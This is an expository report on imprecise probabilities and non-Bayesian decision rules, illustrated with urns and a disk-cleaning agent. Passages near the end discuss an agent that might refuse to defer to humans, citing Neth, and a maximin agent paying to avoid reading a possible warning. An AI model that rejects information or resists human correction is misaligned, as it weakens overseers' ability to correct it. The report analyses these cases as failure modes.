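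Belief functions are in turn a special case of lower probabilities, because each one gives every event its lowest probability across some set of distributions. With three or more outcomes, some lower probabilities are not belief functions. Suppose the valve is open, closed or stuck halfway, and an engineer knows that one of these is impossible and the other two are equally probable, but doesn't know which one is impossible. Each pair of outcomes then has a lower probability of 1/2, and each single outcome has a lower probability of 0. A belief function with those values would need a mass of 1/2 on each of the three pairs, for a total of 1.5, but masses must sum to 1.

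Joseph Halpern's plausibility measures cover all of these. The name is unfortunate, since they are much more general than the plausibility that accompanies a belief function. As Halpern (2014) defines them in *Conditional Plausibility Measures and Bayesian Networks*, a plausibility measure assigns each event a value, which needn't be a number, from a set that may be only partly ordered. It must satisfy three conditions:

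1. The empty set gets the lowest value.
2. The set of all possibilities gets the highest value.
3. No event gets a lower value than an event it contains.

Ranks qualify if a smaller rank counts as more plausible. Because the order may be partial, an agent can leave two events unranked.

A credal set fits this definition in several ways, some of which lose information. Suppose a pump has the same unknown chance of failing each day, strictly between 0 and 1, and the days are independent. "It fails today" and "it fails today and tomorrow" both have a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1, yet the second is less probable under every distribution in the set. Halpern avoids this loss by making an event's value the full list of its probabilities, one for each distribution, and calling one event more plausible than another only if no distribution gives it a lower probability.

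In *Plausibility Measures*, Friedman and Halpern (2013) see the lack of structure as an advantage because they can add assumptions one at a time and find out which ones a result needs. Halpern used this approach to find conditions under which Bayesian network methods also work in other formalisms. These conditions require counterparts of addition and multiplication, and ranks, possibilities and credal sets all meet them. But the three conditions that define a plausibility measure are very weak constraints on what an agent should believe. Huber calls the resulting epistemology "very thin" and knows of no argument that every plausibility measure is a reasonable state of belief.

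### Why ranks don't reduce to belief functions

An agent can convert ranks into possibilities, which correspond to nested belief functions in Shafer's theory. In *A General Non-Probabilistic Theory of Inductive Reasoning*, Spohn (2013) argues that this match between ranking theory and a small part of Shafer's theory holds only until the agent learns something uncertain.

The valve example shows why. Before the report, the robot's focal sets are "closed" and "closed or open", which are nested, as are the report's focal sets, "open" and "closed or open". After Dempster's rule combines them, "closed" and "open" both have mass, and neither contains the other. The plausibilities are now 0.71 and 0.36, but a ranking function must give at least one outcome a rank of 0, which corresponds to a plausibility of 1. Updating a ranking function always produces another ranking function, whereas combining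 a nested belief function with an uncertain report generally doesn't produce a nested one.

This shows that the two theories differ about learning, even where they agree about a single state of belief. The difference is smaller than it sounds for a robot that adds reports. If it rescales the plausibilities of 0.71 and 0.36 so that the larger is 1, it gets 1 and 0.5, the same values the product rule gives for these inputs. The ranking robot lacks the shortfall from 1, which records the conflict. *Belief Functions and Default Reasoning* (2013) treats a rule with exceptions as a conditional belief close to 1 and gets the same inferences as an older probabilistic account of such rules. But that result concerns what follows from a fixed set of rules, so it doesn't answer Spohn's point about learning.

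### Computing costs

Every method is easy to apply to one valve. A plant with 50 valves has about a quadrillion combinations of open and closed, so an agent needs something like a Bayesian network to avoid listing them all.

Exact inference in Bayesian networks is hard in general but efficient for polytrees, which are networks with at most one path between any two variables. Credal networks lose much of this advantage because each table has a set of distributions, and the number of possible combinations multiplies with each table. If each of 20 tables has two extreme distributions, there are about a million Bayesian networks to consider.

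*Propositional and Relational Bayesian Networks Associated with Imprecise and Qualitative Probabilistic Assesments* (2012) notes that credal inference is efficient on polytrees if every variable has two values. But *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks* (2013) proves that under the usual notion of independence, three values are enough to make it NP-hard, even on trees, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Letting each valve be "stuck halfway" as well as open or closed could therefore turn an easy problem into a hard one. Programs can approximate the answer, for example by solving a series of simpler linear problems, as *CREPO* (2021) describes.

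Combining belief functions takes a lot of computation even when each report is as simple as the valve sensor's. *A Belief Model for Conflicting and Uncertain Evidence* (2023) cites a proof that combining many such reports by Dempster's rule is #P-complete, and so as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical puzzle. *Using hierarchies to efficiently combine evidence with Dempster's rule of combination* (Pinto Prieto and de Haan, 2022) analyzes an algorithm that is efficient when the evidence forms a hierarchy, such as reports about a plant, a section of it and a single valve. According to *A Monte-Carlo Algorithm for Dempster-Shafer Belief* (2013), sampling takes time proportional to the number of outcomes and the number of reports, but only if the conflict stays within a fixed limit.

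Some tasks take less computation with possibilities or ranks than with probabilities, because finding a maximum or minimum is easier than computing a sum. One such task is finding the most plausible values of a few variables after observing others. Benferhat, Tabia and Levray show in *Possibilistic networks* that this task is NP-complete with either the product or the minimum rule. For Bayesian networks, it belongs to a class that researchers believe is harder, because the program must also sum over the remaining variables.

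Spohn also considers ranks simpler to compute than probabilities, but using them can still take a lot of computation and memory. Jin and Thielscher store ranked beliefs as a list of weighted sentences. Checking whether the agent believes something after a revision is computationally hard in general, but efficient if the sentences are simple if-then rules. Each revision can also double the list, because the method adds a new sentence for every old one to keep unrelated beliefs independent. Ten unrelated reports can leave 1,023 sentences, which is about the number of focal sets that ten reports can produce for a belief function.

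## Choosing an action without a single probability

After two reports that a valve was open, the robot with a credal set gave "closed" a probability range of 0.20 to 0.54. It still has to decide what to do about the valve. Expected utility requires a single probability, so an agent with any other kind of belief state needs a different rule for choosing. Two agents with the same beliefs can act differently under different rules.

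### Four bets on one urn

Ellsberg's original urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Somebody draws one ball at random, and the probability b that it is black could be anything from 0 to 2/3. Each of four bets pays $100 if it wins, and each dollar is worth one unit of utility.

| Bet wins on | Expected payoff | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 33.3 | 33.3 |
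| Black | 100b | 0 to 66.7 |
| Red or yellow | 100(1 − b) | 33.3 to 100 |
| Black or yellow | 66.7 | 66.7 |

People commonly prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". An agent that maximizes its expected payoff can't have both preferences, because the first requires b, the probability of black, to be below 1/3 and the second requires it to be above 1/3.

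Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, suggested that many people act as if the worst were somewhat more likely than their best estimates indicate, though they don't actually expect it. His rule takes a weighted average of the expected payoff under the agent's best guess and the lowest expected payoff under any distribution in the set. With a best guess of b = 1/3 and equal weights, black is worth 16.7 and red 33.3, while "red or yellow" is worth 50 and "black or yellow" 66.7.

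### Rules that rank every option

Maximin expected utility uses no best guess and chooses the act with the highest lower expectation. In the urn example, the lower expectation is 33.3 for red and 0 for black, and 66.7 for "black or yellow" and 33.3 for "red or yellow". The rule therefore chooses red and "black or yellow", which is the common pattern. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms about preferences in 1989. Infra-Bayesianism, a recent theory of learning agents, also uses it.

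The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a less extreme rule, which values an act at

α × lower expectation + (1 − α) × upper expectation,

where α, the pessimism index, is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.75, black is worth 16.7 and "red or yellow" is worth 50, so the agent shows the common pattern. Any α above 1/2 gives that pattern, any α below 1/2 gives the reverse, and an agent with α = 1/2 is indifferent in both choices. Some people do have the reverse preferences, and Ellsberg thought them no less reasonable.

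*Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2018) explains an argument for Hurwicz's rule that starts from complete ignorance. Kenneth Arrow and Hurwicz required, among other things, that adding a new option never change which of the old ones is better, and that splitting a state into two with identical payoffs make no difference. They showed that the choice can then depend only on each act's best and worst outcomes. The designer still has to choose α.

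Both rules keep Savage's requirement of a complete, transitive ranking but give up the sure-thing principle, which the common pattern violates.

### Rules that only eliminate options

Under maximality, which Walley favored, an agent prefers one act to another only if the first has a higher expected utility under every distribution in its set. It may choose any act as long as it doesn't prefer another available act to it. E-admissibility instead allows an act only if it has the highest expected utility under at least one distribution in the set. In the urn, red is better than black for some values of b and worse for others, so both rules allow either bet. They also allow either bet in the second choice, so they permit the common pattern without recommending it.

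E-admissibility and maximality always agree when there are two options, but they can differ when there are three. Suppose the agent can bet on black, bet on yellow or take $30 for certain. The expected payoffs of the two bets always sum to 66.7, so at least one is worth 33.3 or more. The $30 is therefore never the best option, so E-admissibility eliminates it. Maximality allows it, because neither bet is better than the $30 under every distribution. Maximin picks it, because the lowest expected payoff of each bet is 0.

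E-admissibility looks right in this case, because an agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between black and yellow has an expected payoff of about $33.30 whatever the urn contains. If this coin toss is one of its options, maximality also eliminates the $30, and maximin picks the toss. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) gives a similar example, where maximin picks a certain 2.35 although a random choice between two other acts has an expected payoff of 2.40 under every distribution.

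Interval dominance is weaker still, eliminating an act only if its upper expectation is below another act's lower expectation. For 100 acts, an agent computes 200 expectations under this rule, compared with 9,900 under maximality. Troffaes suggests using interval dominance as a quick first pass, because it never eliminates an act that maximality or E-admissibility would allow.

None of these rules satisfies completeness, but maximality and E-admissibility satisfy the sure-thing principle. Under any one distribution, an outcome that two acts share adds the same amount to both expected utilities, so changing it can't affect which is higher.

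When several acts remain, the agent could pick one at random, use maximin to choose among them, gather more evidence or ask a person. Jon Williamson objects that incomparable options lead to paralysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that being able to represent options as incomparable is one reason to use sets of probabilities. That is a good defense of representing beliefs this way, but a working agent always does something, even if it only waits. When its credal set is wide, the designer's choice of fallback will determine much of its behavior. Asking a person is an attractive fallback, because several acts remain precisely when the agent's evidence doesn't settle which is best.

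### Choquet expectation and betting probabilities

Schmeidler and Gilboa also developed a theory in which the agent gives each event a weight, and the weights of an event and its negation needn't sum to 1. To find the Choquet expectation of an act, the agent starts with the worst payoff and adds each step up to the next-higher payoff, multiplied by the weight of getting at least that higher payoff.

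Suppose an act pays 10 on red, 60 on black and 100 on yellow, and the weights come from a belief function that puts mass 1/3 on red and 2/3 on "black or yellow". The agent is sure of getting at least 10, so it starts with 10. It adds 50 × 2/3, because its belief in getting at least 60 is 2/3, and 40 × 0, because none of its evidence specifically supports yellow, the only color that pays 100. The total is 43.3.

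When the weights come from a belief function, the Choquet expectation equals the lowest expected utility across the compatible distributions, so the agent chooses as it would under maximin. The theory also allows other weights. The common pattern of choices appears whenever black has a weight below 1/3 and "red or yellow" has a weight below 2/3. The theory still ranks all acts, but the sure-thing principle holds only among acts that order the states the same way from worst to best.

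Smets derives betting probabilities by dividing each mass equally among the outcomes in its set. In the urn, the mass of 2/3 on "black or yellow" becomes 1/3 for each color. Red also has 1/3, so the agent is indifferent in both of Ellsberg's choices. Smets's main argument was that an agent forced to bet needs probabilities to avoid a Dutch book.

The betting probabilities depend on how finely the agent divides the outcomes. If it distinguishes light yellow from dark yellow, the mass of 2/3 splits three ways, and black gets only 2/9. The agent now prefers betting on red to betting on black, though it has learned nothing about the urn. Denœux calls the choice of division a critical and often overlooked design issue. If the division stays fixed, the agent's ranking is complete and obeys the sure-thing principle. Pearl's objection concerned learning. After Dempster's rule updates the masses,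 the new betting probabilities may differ from those conditionalization would have given, so the agent can prefer an act whatever it learns and yet not prefer it beforehand.

### Choosing with possibilities and ranks

Possibility theory puts utilities on the same scale from 0 to 1 as possibilities. Its pessimistic criterion scores an act by

the lowest value of max(1 − π(w), u(w)) over all outcomes w,

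so a bad outcome lowers the score only as far as it is possible. The optimistic criterion uses the highest value of min(π(w), u(w)). For a bet that the agent simply wins or loses, these scores are the necessity and the possibility of winning.

No possibility distribution produces Ellsberg's pattern under the pessimistic criterion. To prefer red to black, the agent must give both black and yellow a possibility below 1. Red must then have a possibility of 1, so "black or yellow" has a necessity of 0 and the agent can't prefer a bet on it to any other bet. The optimistic criterion can't produce the pattern either, because red would have to be both more and less possible than black.

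In 2000, Phan Giang and Prakash Shenoy developed a utility theory for ranks. Spohn explains it with a choice between jobs. An academic with a secure job is offered a more exciting one, which will lead either to tenure, the best outcome, or to unemployment, the worst. Under the theory, she values every other outcome by comparing it to a prospect whose only possible outcomes are these two. Suppose she values keeping her present job as much as a prospect in which she has no belief about which of the two will happen. She should then accept the offer if she believes, even weakly, that it will lead to tenure.

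Suppose her present employer offers her a chance of promotion, and being promoted is as good as believing in tenure with a firmness of 1. If she isn't promoted, she keeps her present job. To value a prospect, the theory adds ranks where expected utility multiplies by probabilities, and takes a minimum where expected utility adds. The chance of promotion is therefore worth the smaller of 1 and the firmness of her belief that she will be promoted, so she should take the new job if she believes in tenure with a firmness of 2. The employer's offer has the same value whether she believes in the promotion with a firmness of 1 or 100, whereas its expected utility would rise with every increase in the probability of promotion.

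In Ellsberg's urn, the agent disbelieves none of the colors, so each has a rank of 0 and all four bets are equally good.

These decision theories for possibilities and ranks keep a complete ranking of actions but weaken the sure-thing principle. If two actions have the same outcome in some states, changing that shared outcome can turn a preference between the actions into a tie but can't reverse the preference.

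### A small chance of catastrophe

Suppose the disk-cleaning agent can delete a folder or compress it. Compressing has a utility of 1 whatever the folder holds. Deleting has a utility of 10, or −10,000 if the folder holds the only copy of the company's legal records. If the probability of that is p, deleting has an expected utility of 10 − 10,010p, which is higher than 1 only if p is below about 0.0009.

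In this example, the agent's credal set includes every p from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, and a Bayesian agent, for comparison, has a p of 1 in 10,000. The agent that uses betting probabilities has a belief function with the same bounds as the credal set.

| Rule | Value of deleting | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 9.00 | Delete |
| Maximin | −0.01 | Compress |
| Hurwicz, α = 0.5 | 4.94 | Delete |
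| Hurwicz, α = 0.9 | 0.98 | Compress |
| Maximality or E-admissibility | −0.01 to 9.90 | Either |
| Betting probability, one kind of record | 4.94 | Delete |
| Betting probability, ten kinds of record | 0.89 | Compress |

In the last row, the agent has divided the irreplaceable records into ten kinds, so ten of the eleven outcomes that share the uncommitted mass are disasters. A longer list of disasters makes this agent more cautious even if the evidence is the same.

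Here too, the maximin agent's decision depends on the upper end of its set. If the highest p were 1 in 2,000, it would delete the folder. A designer who wants to be safe might therefore admit every distribution. As Troffaes notes, maximin then ranks acts only by their worst outcomes. The agent would still compress the folder in this example. But if compressing could also destroy the records through some very unlikely fault, both acts would be worth −10,000, and the agent would have no reason to prefer compressing, even if it were a million times safer.

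Maximin doesn't always favor doing less. If the set includes a distribution under which a full disk is likely to crash the server and destroy the records, the agent might delete the folder to prevent that. The agent's caution, and what it is cautious about, depend on which distributions its designer includes.

A coarse scale can hide the danger. Suppose a possibilistic agent has only five levels, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. It assigns a utility of 0 to losing the records, 0.5 to compressing and 1 to a successful deletion. If the loss has a possibility of 0.25, the pessimistic criterion gives deletion a score of 0.75, which is higher than the 0.5 for compressing, so the agent deletes the folder. The level 0.25 might cover both a chance of 1 in 100 and a chance of 1 in 10 million. Making the loss a thousand times worse wouldn't change the decision, because its utility is already at the bottom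 of the scale.

Ranks have the same problem if each step is large. If one rank stands for a factor of 1,000, chances of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 both round to a rank of 1. The expected utility of deletion is about −90 in the first case and 9 in the second, but an agent that has only the rank must make the same decision in both.

### Is aversion to ambiguity rational?

Ellsberg presented his bets to leading economists and statisticians. Some of them, including Savage, kept to the common pattern after Ellsberg showed them that it violated Savage's axioms. Savage had defended the axioms as principles that a person would want to follow on reflection, so these deliberate violations counted against the axioms by his own standard.

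It is less clear how many people have such preferences. In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve used an urn with ten red balls and twenty that were black or white to find the point at which people were indifferent between risky and ambiguous bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites this experiment as evidence that Ellsberg's pattern is rarer than researchers usually assume. Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain the pattern by people's suspicion of anyone who offers them a bet. If they are right, the pattern is also a poor guide to choices where nobody is trying to cheat. Neither the experiment nor this explanation settles whether an agent with weak evidence ought to be cautious.

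The decision theorist Howard Raiffa argued that these preferences are a mistake. His argument compares two plans that depend on a fair coin. Under plan A, the bettor bets on red after heads and on "black or yellow" after tails. Under plan B, the bettor bets on black after heads and on "red or yellow" after tails. Someone with Ellsberg's preferences prefers plan A's bet whichever way the coin lands, yet both plans have exactly a 50 percent chance of winning, whatever color the ball is.

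A maximin agent can accept that the plans are equally good, but it must then deny the sure-thing principle, which says that a plan is better overall if it is better however the coin lands. The agent had already rejected that principle, so Raiffa's argument will persuade only people who already accept it. The argument does show that an agent can sometimes remove ambiguity by randomizing, as when it tosses a coin to choose between black and yellow. In such cases, the agent has little reason to pay to avoid ambiguity.

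The disk-cleaning agent can't protect itself by randomizing, because under the distribution in which p is 1 in 1,000, any random choice between deleting and compressing is worse than compressing. The case for caution is therefore stronger here than in the urn example, though a Bayesian would still object to basing the choice on the least favorable distribution.

Spohn finds little discussion of whether the axioms of the alternatives to expected utility are good requirements for a rational agent, and few applications beyond small examples. He doesn't know, for instance, what an equilibrium between players who randomize their moves would be in terms of ranks or possibilities. This is a practical problem for a designer whose agent must deal with other agents.

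## Choices over time and the value of information

A decision rule that gives sensible answers to single choices can give bad ones to a series of choices. Elga's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010) used this to argue that a perfectly rational agent never has imprecise probabilities. Elga starts with a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste from a bag. An exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems wrong, and a wide interval such as 0.1 to 0.8 seems natural.

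### Two bets that guarantee a gain

Let H be a proposition to which an agent gives that interval. Somebody offers the agent bet A, which loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise. Immediately afterwards, they offer bet B, which wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise. The agent knows in advance that both offers are coming, values every dollar equally, and learns nothing about H between the offers.

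| Plan | If H is true | If H is false | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take only A | −10 | 15 | −5 to 12.5 |
| Take only B | 15 | −10 | −7.5 to 10 |
| Take both | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Elga's main premise is that a rational agent in this position takes at least one bet, because refusing both is certain to leave it $5 worse off than taking both. A Bayesian always takes at least one, since bet A is attractive if the probability of H is below 0.6 and bet B is attractive if it is above 0.4. But for the agent with the interval, each bet considered alone is good under some distributions and bad under others. Maximality and E-admissibility therefore allow it to refuse A and then B. Elga notes that someone could design such a pair of bets for any imprecise probability.

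The other premise is that no acceptable rule for imprecise probabilities prevents this. An agent could bet as if its probability were the midpoint of the interval, 0.45. A ticket that pays $100 if H is true would then be worth exactly $45 to the agent, a value as arbitrary as the exact probability it was trying to avoid. The remaining rules make the second choice depend on the first, and Elga considers three of them.

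### Connecting the two choices

An agent could narrow its beliefs to fit what it has done. After refusing A, it would drop the distributions under which A was a good bet, leaving an interval of 0.6 to 0.8, and would then accept B. Elga objects that this agent changes its mind without evidence. If it were unsure about rain, it would become confident of rain after putting on a poncho, or of dry weather after putting on a suede jacket.

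Alternatively, the agent could keep its beliefs but plan to accept B when it refuses A, and then stick to the plan. Or it could judge whole sequences of choices, so that it may refuse either bet but not both. Elga objects to both proposals on the same grounds. Bet B has the same consequences for an agent that has refused A as for one that was never offered A. If both agents care only about money, Elga sees no reason why only one of them may refuse B. Defenders of sticking to plans reply that agents who do so sometimes get more of what they want.

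This objection matters less to a designer than to a philosopher. A designer can build an agent that compares the four plans in the table and rules out only "refuse both", the one plan that is worse than another under every distribution. But nobody can then predict what the agent will do with bet B without knowing what it turned down earlier.

Others reject the main premise. Isaac Levi, who proposed E-admissibility, accepted that an agent may refuse both bets, because it need not judge two separate choices by the same distribution. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also find Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices too strong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they add that his argument, if it worked, would also show that any two goods are comparable.

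Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, replied that Elga hadn't shown that imprecise theories violate his principle. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, conceded that at least one rule, maximin, escapes the argument if the agent looks ahead. If the agent took bet A, it would also take bet B, because adding B replaces a lower expectation of −5 with a certain gain of 5. If it refused A, it would also refuse B, whose lower expectation is −7.5, and gain nothing. An agent that foresees this takes A and then B. But Elga also points out that maximin sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information.

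### Why information helps a Bayesian

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a Bayesian never has a reason to do this. If an agent maximizes expected utility, is certain to conditionalize, and can learn which of several propositions E is true at no cost, then

Σ P(E) × max EU(act given E) ≥ max EU(act).

The left side is the expected value of learning first and then choosing the best act, and the right side is the value of choosing now. The inequality holds because the act that looks best now will still be available after any evidence, and its expected utility now is the average of its expected utilities after each possible piece of evidence. Picking the best act separately for each piece of evidence can't do worse than that average.

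Without reading the log, the disk-cleaning agent from the start of the report would leave the folder alone, which is worth 0. There is an 80 percent chance that the log shows no opening, in which case deletion is worth 4. Otherwise the agent still leaves the folder alone, for a value of 0. Reading the log first is therefore worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2.

Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the argument to Hosiasson in 1931 and to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. The theorem assumes that learning changes nothing except the agent's beliefs. For example, the murderer's name isn't free information to somebody about to read a detective novel, because learning it also spoils the book.

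The requirement that the agent be certain to conditionalize is harder to meet. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) points out that exact conditionalization is NP-hard, and that if an agent has any chance of updating differently, there is some situation in which rejecting free information has higher expected utility than accepting it. A real Bayesian agent can only approximate the update rule, so it has a weaker guarantee than Good's ideal agent. Neth worries that such an agent might refuse to defer to humans.

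### Paying not to know

Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show how the theorem fails for imprecise probabilities. In their example, two urns, X and Y, hold ten marbles each. Ten of the 20 marbles are black and ten are white, but the agent doesn't know how they are divided between the urns. Somebody chooses an urn by tossing a fair coin and draws a marble from it. A bet on black wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white.

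However the marbles are divided, the probability of black is 1/2, so the bet has an expected value of 1 and a maximin agent takes it. If the agent first learns which urn the coin toss selected, the probability of black dilates to the whole range from 0 to 1, whichever urn it was. The bet's lower expectation then falls to −1, and the agent refuses it. An agent that looks ahead therefore values learning at 0 and not learning at 1, so it will pay any amount below 1 not to be told.

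The agent would do better to learn which urn it was and take the bet anyway, since it would have the same bet without paying the fee. Learning also has a higher expected value than not learning under every distribution in the agent's set, provided the agent will act on that distribution afterwards. For example, if all the black marbles are in X, an agent that knew this would bet only if told "X", which makes learning worth 1.5. The maximin agent, however, knows that it will refuse the bet after either answer.

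Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld presented a similar case in 2008. In 1996 they had found that Good's theorem can also fail for a single distribution, if its probabilities add up correctly only for finite lists of possibilities. Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, argue that an agent with a set of distributions is sometimes better off ignoring relevant information. Ignoring the urn's name would solve the problem here, but the agent would have to keep ignoring the name after hearing it, when its own rule would lead it to refuse the bet.

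Bradley and Steele prefer to replace maximin with maximality. Under maximality, the agent may either take or refuse the bet after learning the urn, and can't predict which it will do. Under the distribution with all the black marbles in X, learning could be worth as little as −0.5 or as much as 1.5, so neither learning nor paying to avoid it is clearly better. Bradley and Steele prove that maximality always allows an agent to accept free information. After any evidence, the act that is best under a given distribution is still allowed, so by Good's theorem learning could turn out at least as well as not learning under that distribution.

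Maximality still allows the agent to pay to avoid information, and Bradley and Steele think that no plausible rule for imprecise probabilities does better. They prefer a rule that sometimes permits this to one that requires it. By their theorem, maximality always permits accepting free information, so a designer can go further and instruct the agent to accept it every time.

### Keeping a plan after new evidence

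An agent is dynamically consistent if, after learning something new, it still wants to carry out the plan it preferred beforehand. A maximin agent can violate this condition. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, illustrate this with a version of Ellsberg's urn that holds 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow. In their example, the agent's probability of drawing red ranges from 1/4 to 5/12.

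Suppose a ticket pays $100 if the ball is yellow. If the ball is black or red, the ticket pays $100 only if the agent bet on that color. The agent learns whether the ball is yellow before it chooses between black and red.

| Bet | Lowest expected payoff beforehand | After hearing "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 58.3 | 44.4 |
| Red | 66.7 | 42.9 |

The agent plans to bet on red, because "red or yellow" has a known chance of 2/3. Once it learns that the ball isn't yellow, that advantage disappears and it prefers black.

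A trader could exploit this. Suppose the agent starts with a ticket on "black or yellow" and doesn't look ahead. It will pay $8 to exchange it for a ticket on "red or yellow". If it then learns that the ball isn't yellow, it will pay another $1 to change its bet back to black, leaving it with its original ticket and $9 less. If the ball is yellow, it wins the $100 it would have won anyway, but it has paid $8. An agent that looks ahead avoids this loss by refusing the first exchange, but it would pay for a guarantee that nobody will tell it whether the ball is yellow.

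Hanany and Klibanoff restore consistency by letting the update depend on the agent's plan. If the agent planned to bet on red, it conditionalizes only distributions that give black a probability of at most 1/2 after the news. If it planned to bet on black, it uses only those that give black at least 1/2. The same news then leads to different beliefs depending on which bet the agent holds, much as in Elga's poncho example. (Infra-Bayesianism also uses more than the evidence, by keeping track of what the agent would have gained had the evidence been different.)

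Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, restrict the credal set instead. They proved that an agent that follows maximin at every stage is dynamically consistent if and only if its set is rectangular and it conditionalizes each distribution separately. In a rectangular set, any member's probabilities for the next piece of evidence can go with any members' beliefs after it. If the agent is about to learn whether E is true, then for any P, Q and R in the set, the set must also contain

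R(E) × P(· given E) + R(not-E) × Q(· given not-E).

In the urn, "not yellow" has a probability between 7/12 and 3/4, and black has a probability between 4/9 and 4/7 once yellow is ruled out. If the set must include every combination of these probabilities, the probability of black runs from 0.26 to 0.43, so the set no longer reflects the agent's knowledge that exactly a third of the balls are black. The lowest expected payoff beforehand is now 58.3 for black and 57.1 for red, so the agent plans to bet on black and does so. Its choices are consistent over time, but they no longer show Ellsberg's pattern.

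The drawback is clearer in the example of the two urns of marbles, where a rectangular set gives black a probability anywhere from 0 to 1 from the start. The agent no longer pays to avoid learning which urn the coin flip selected, because it would refuse the bet either way.

A set that is rectangular for one order of evidence may not be rectangular for another. If the agent were going to hear whether the ball was red instead of whether it was yellow, it would need a different set. A designer would therefore have to know in advance what the agent will learn and when. Epstein and Michel Le Breton found in 1993 that demanding consistency for every possible piece of evidence rules out almost all non-Bayesian beliefs.

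The conflict is less severe if the agent's preferences can be incomplete. *Dynamic Inconsistency and Inefficiency of Equilibrium* (Zierhut, 2019) finds that for traders with incomplete preferences over a set of priors, conditionalizing every prior guarantees dynamic consistency. If a plan is better under every distribution than changing course after some piece of evidence, it will still be better under every distribution once the evidence arrives. But when the better option depends on the distribution, an agent can still switch from one option to another.

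### What an adversary can take

An agent that refuses both of Elga's bets only misses a gain, but an agent that makes the ticket exchanges or pays to avoid information loses money it already had.

Suppose a maximin agent assigns a value of 2 to deleting a folder, based on an audit. As in the earlier example, an anonymous message from a source of completely unknown reliability would make it leave the folder alone. If it looks ahead, it will therefore sacrifice up to 2 units of utility to avoid reading the message. Missing the message is a bigger problem than the lost utility, because the message might be a genuine warning.

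An agent with incomplete preferences can be exploited by a simpler trick. An agent with the interval of 0.1 to 0.8 for H has $45. A trader offers to exchange the $45 for a ticket that pays $100 if H is true. The ticket's expected value is anywhere from $10 to $80, so maximality allows the exchange. The trader then offers $40 for the ticket, and maximality allows that too. The agent has lost $5 whether or not H is true, and the trader can repeat both offers.

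The agent can prevent this loss by never accepting a position that is certain to be worse than one it has given up. Having given up $45, it refuses the $40. It can always follow this policy in such exchanges, as long as it can always keep what it has. If a new offer isn't certain to be better than its present position, it can decline. If the offer is certain to be better, it can accept, because anything it gave up that was certain to beat the offer would also have been certain to beat its present position, which the policy rules out.

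The next table applies these results to agents that know which offers are coming. The policy in the last row also covers whole plans, such as taking both of Elga's bets.

| Agent | Can it refuse both of Elga's bets? | Can it suffer a certain loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, certain to conditionalize | No | No |
| Maximin, not looking ahead | Yes | Yes, by exchanging tickets |
| Maximin, looking ahead | No | Yes, by paying to avoid information |
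| The same with a rectangular set | No | No, if evidence comes in the expected order |
| Maximality or E-admissibility | Yes, but it needn't | Yes, but it needn't |
| Maximality with the policy | No | No, if it remembers what it gave up |

Elga would object that an agent following the policy treats identical offers differently depending on its history. For an AI agent, memory is the more practical difficulty. If the agent's memory resets between sessions, a trader can sell it the ticket for $45 in one session and buy it back for $40 in the next. The same can happen to two copies of an agent that share an account but not a record of their trades, since one can buy the ticket and the other can sell it at a loss.

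## Infra-Bayesianism and agents that plan for the worst environment

Suppose two yes-or-no questions, A and B, are each equally likely to have the answer yes or no, independently of the other. A powerful predictor called Omega asks an agent one of them. The agent can bet on yes, bet on no or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob, a Bayesian, gives each answer a 50 percent chance, so he expects to gain $0.05 on average from a bet and takes it.

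But Omega knows the true answers and can predict what Bob will say. There is only a 1 in 4 chance that Bob would be right about both questions. Otherwise Omega asks him one that he will get wrong, so his expected result is

0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475 dollars a round.

Ingrid's credal set covers every way Omega might choose the question. Whatever answers she plans to give, their expected value is −0.475 under some distribution in the set, while declining is worth 0 under every distribution. She follows maximin expected utility, so she declines.

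Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning agents that the researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020. Each hypothesis is a set of environments, and the agent plans for the worst environment in that set. The aim is to let an agent act well in a world too complicated for it to describe.

### Could a Bayesian escape?

Bob assumes that the right answer to Omega's question doesn't depend on the answer he gives. Any Bayesian who assumes this will bet, because either yes or no must seem at least 50 percent likely, so one of the two bets must seem to be worth at least $0.05. Being suspicious of Omega doesn't help. If Bob reasons that Omega expected him to say yes, he will conclude that the answer is probably no and bet on that, but Omega will have predicted this too.

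A Bayesian can drop the assumption and use a model in which Bob's plan affects Omega's choice, because Omega chooses a question after predicting Bob's answers. In that model, any plan to answer both questions is worth −0.475 and a plan to answer only one of them is worth −0.50, so Bob declines.

Bob could also learn this from experience. Suppose he starts with a 1 percent credence that he will be wrong three times in four whatever he says. After 20 rounds, he has lost 15 times and is down $9.50, and his credence has risen to 12 percent, which is enough to make him stop betting.

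The problem would also change if Bob or Ingrid could answer by tossing a fair coin that Omega can't predict. They would then be right half the time however Omega chose the question, and betting really would be worth $0.05. Infra-Bayesians usually treat a source of random numbers as part of the environment, so the agent can allow for it being biased or readable by somebody else.

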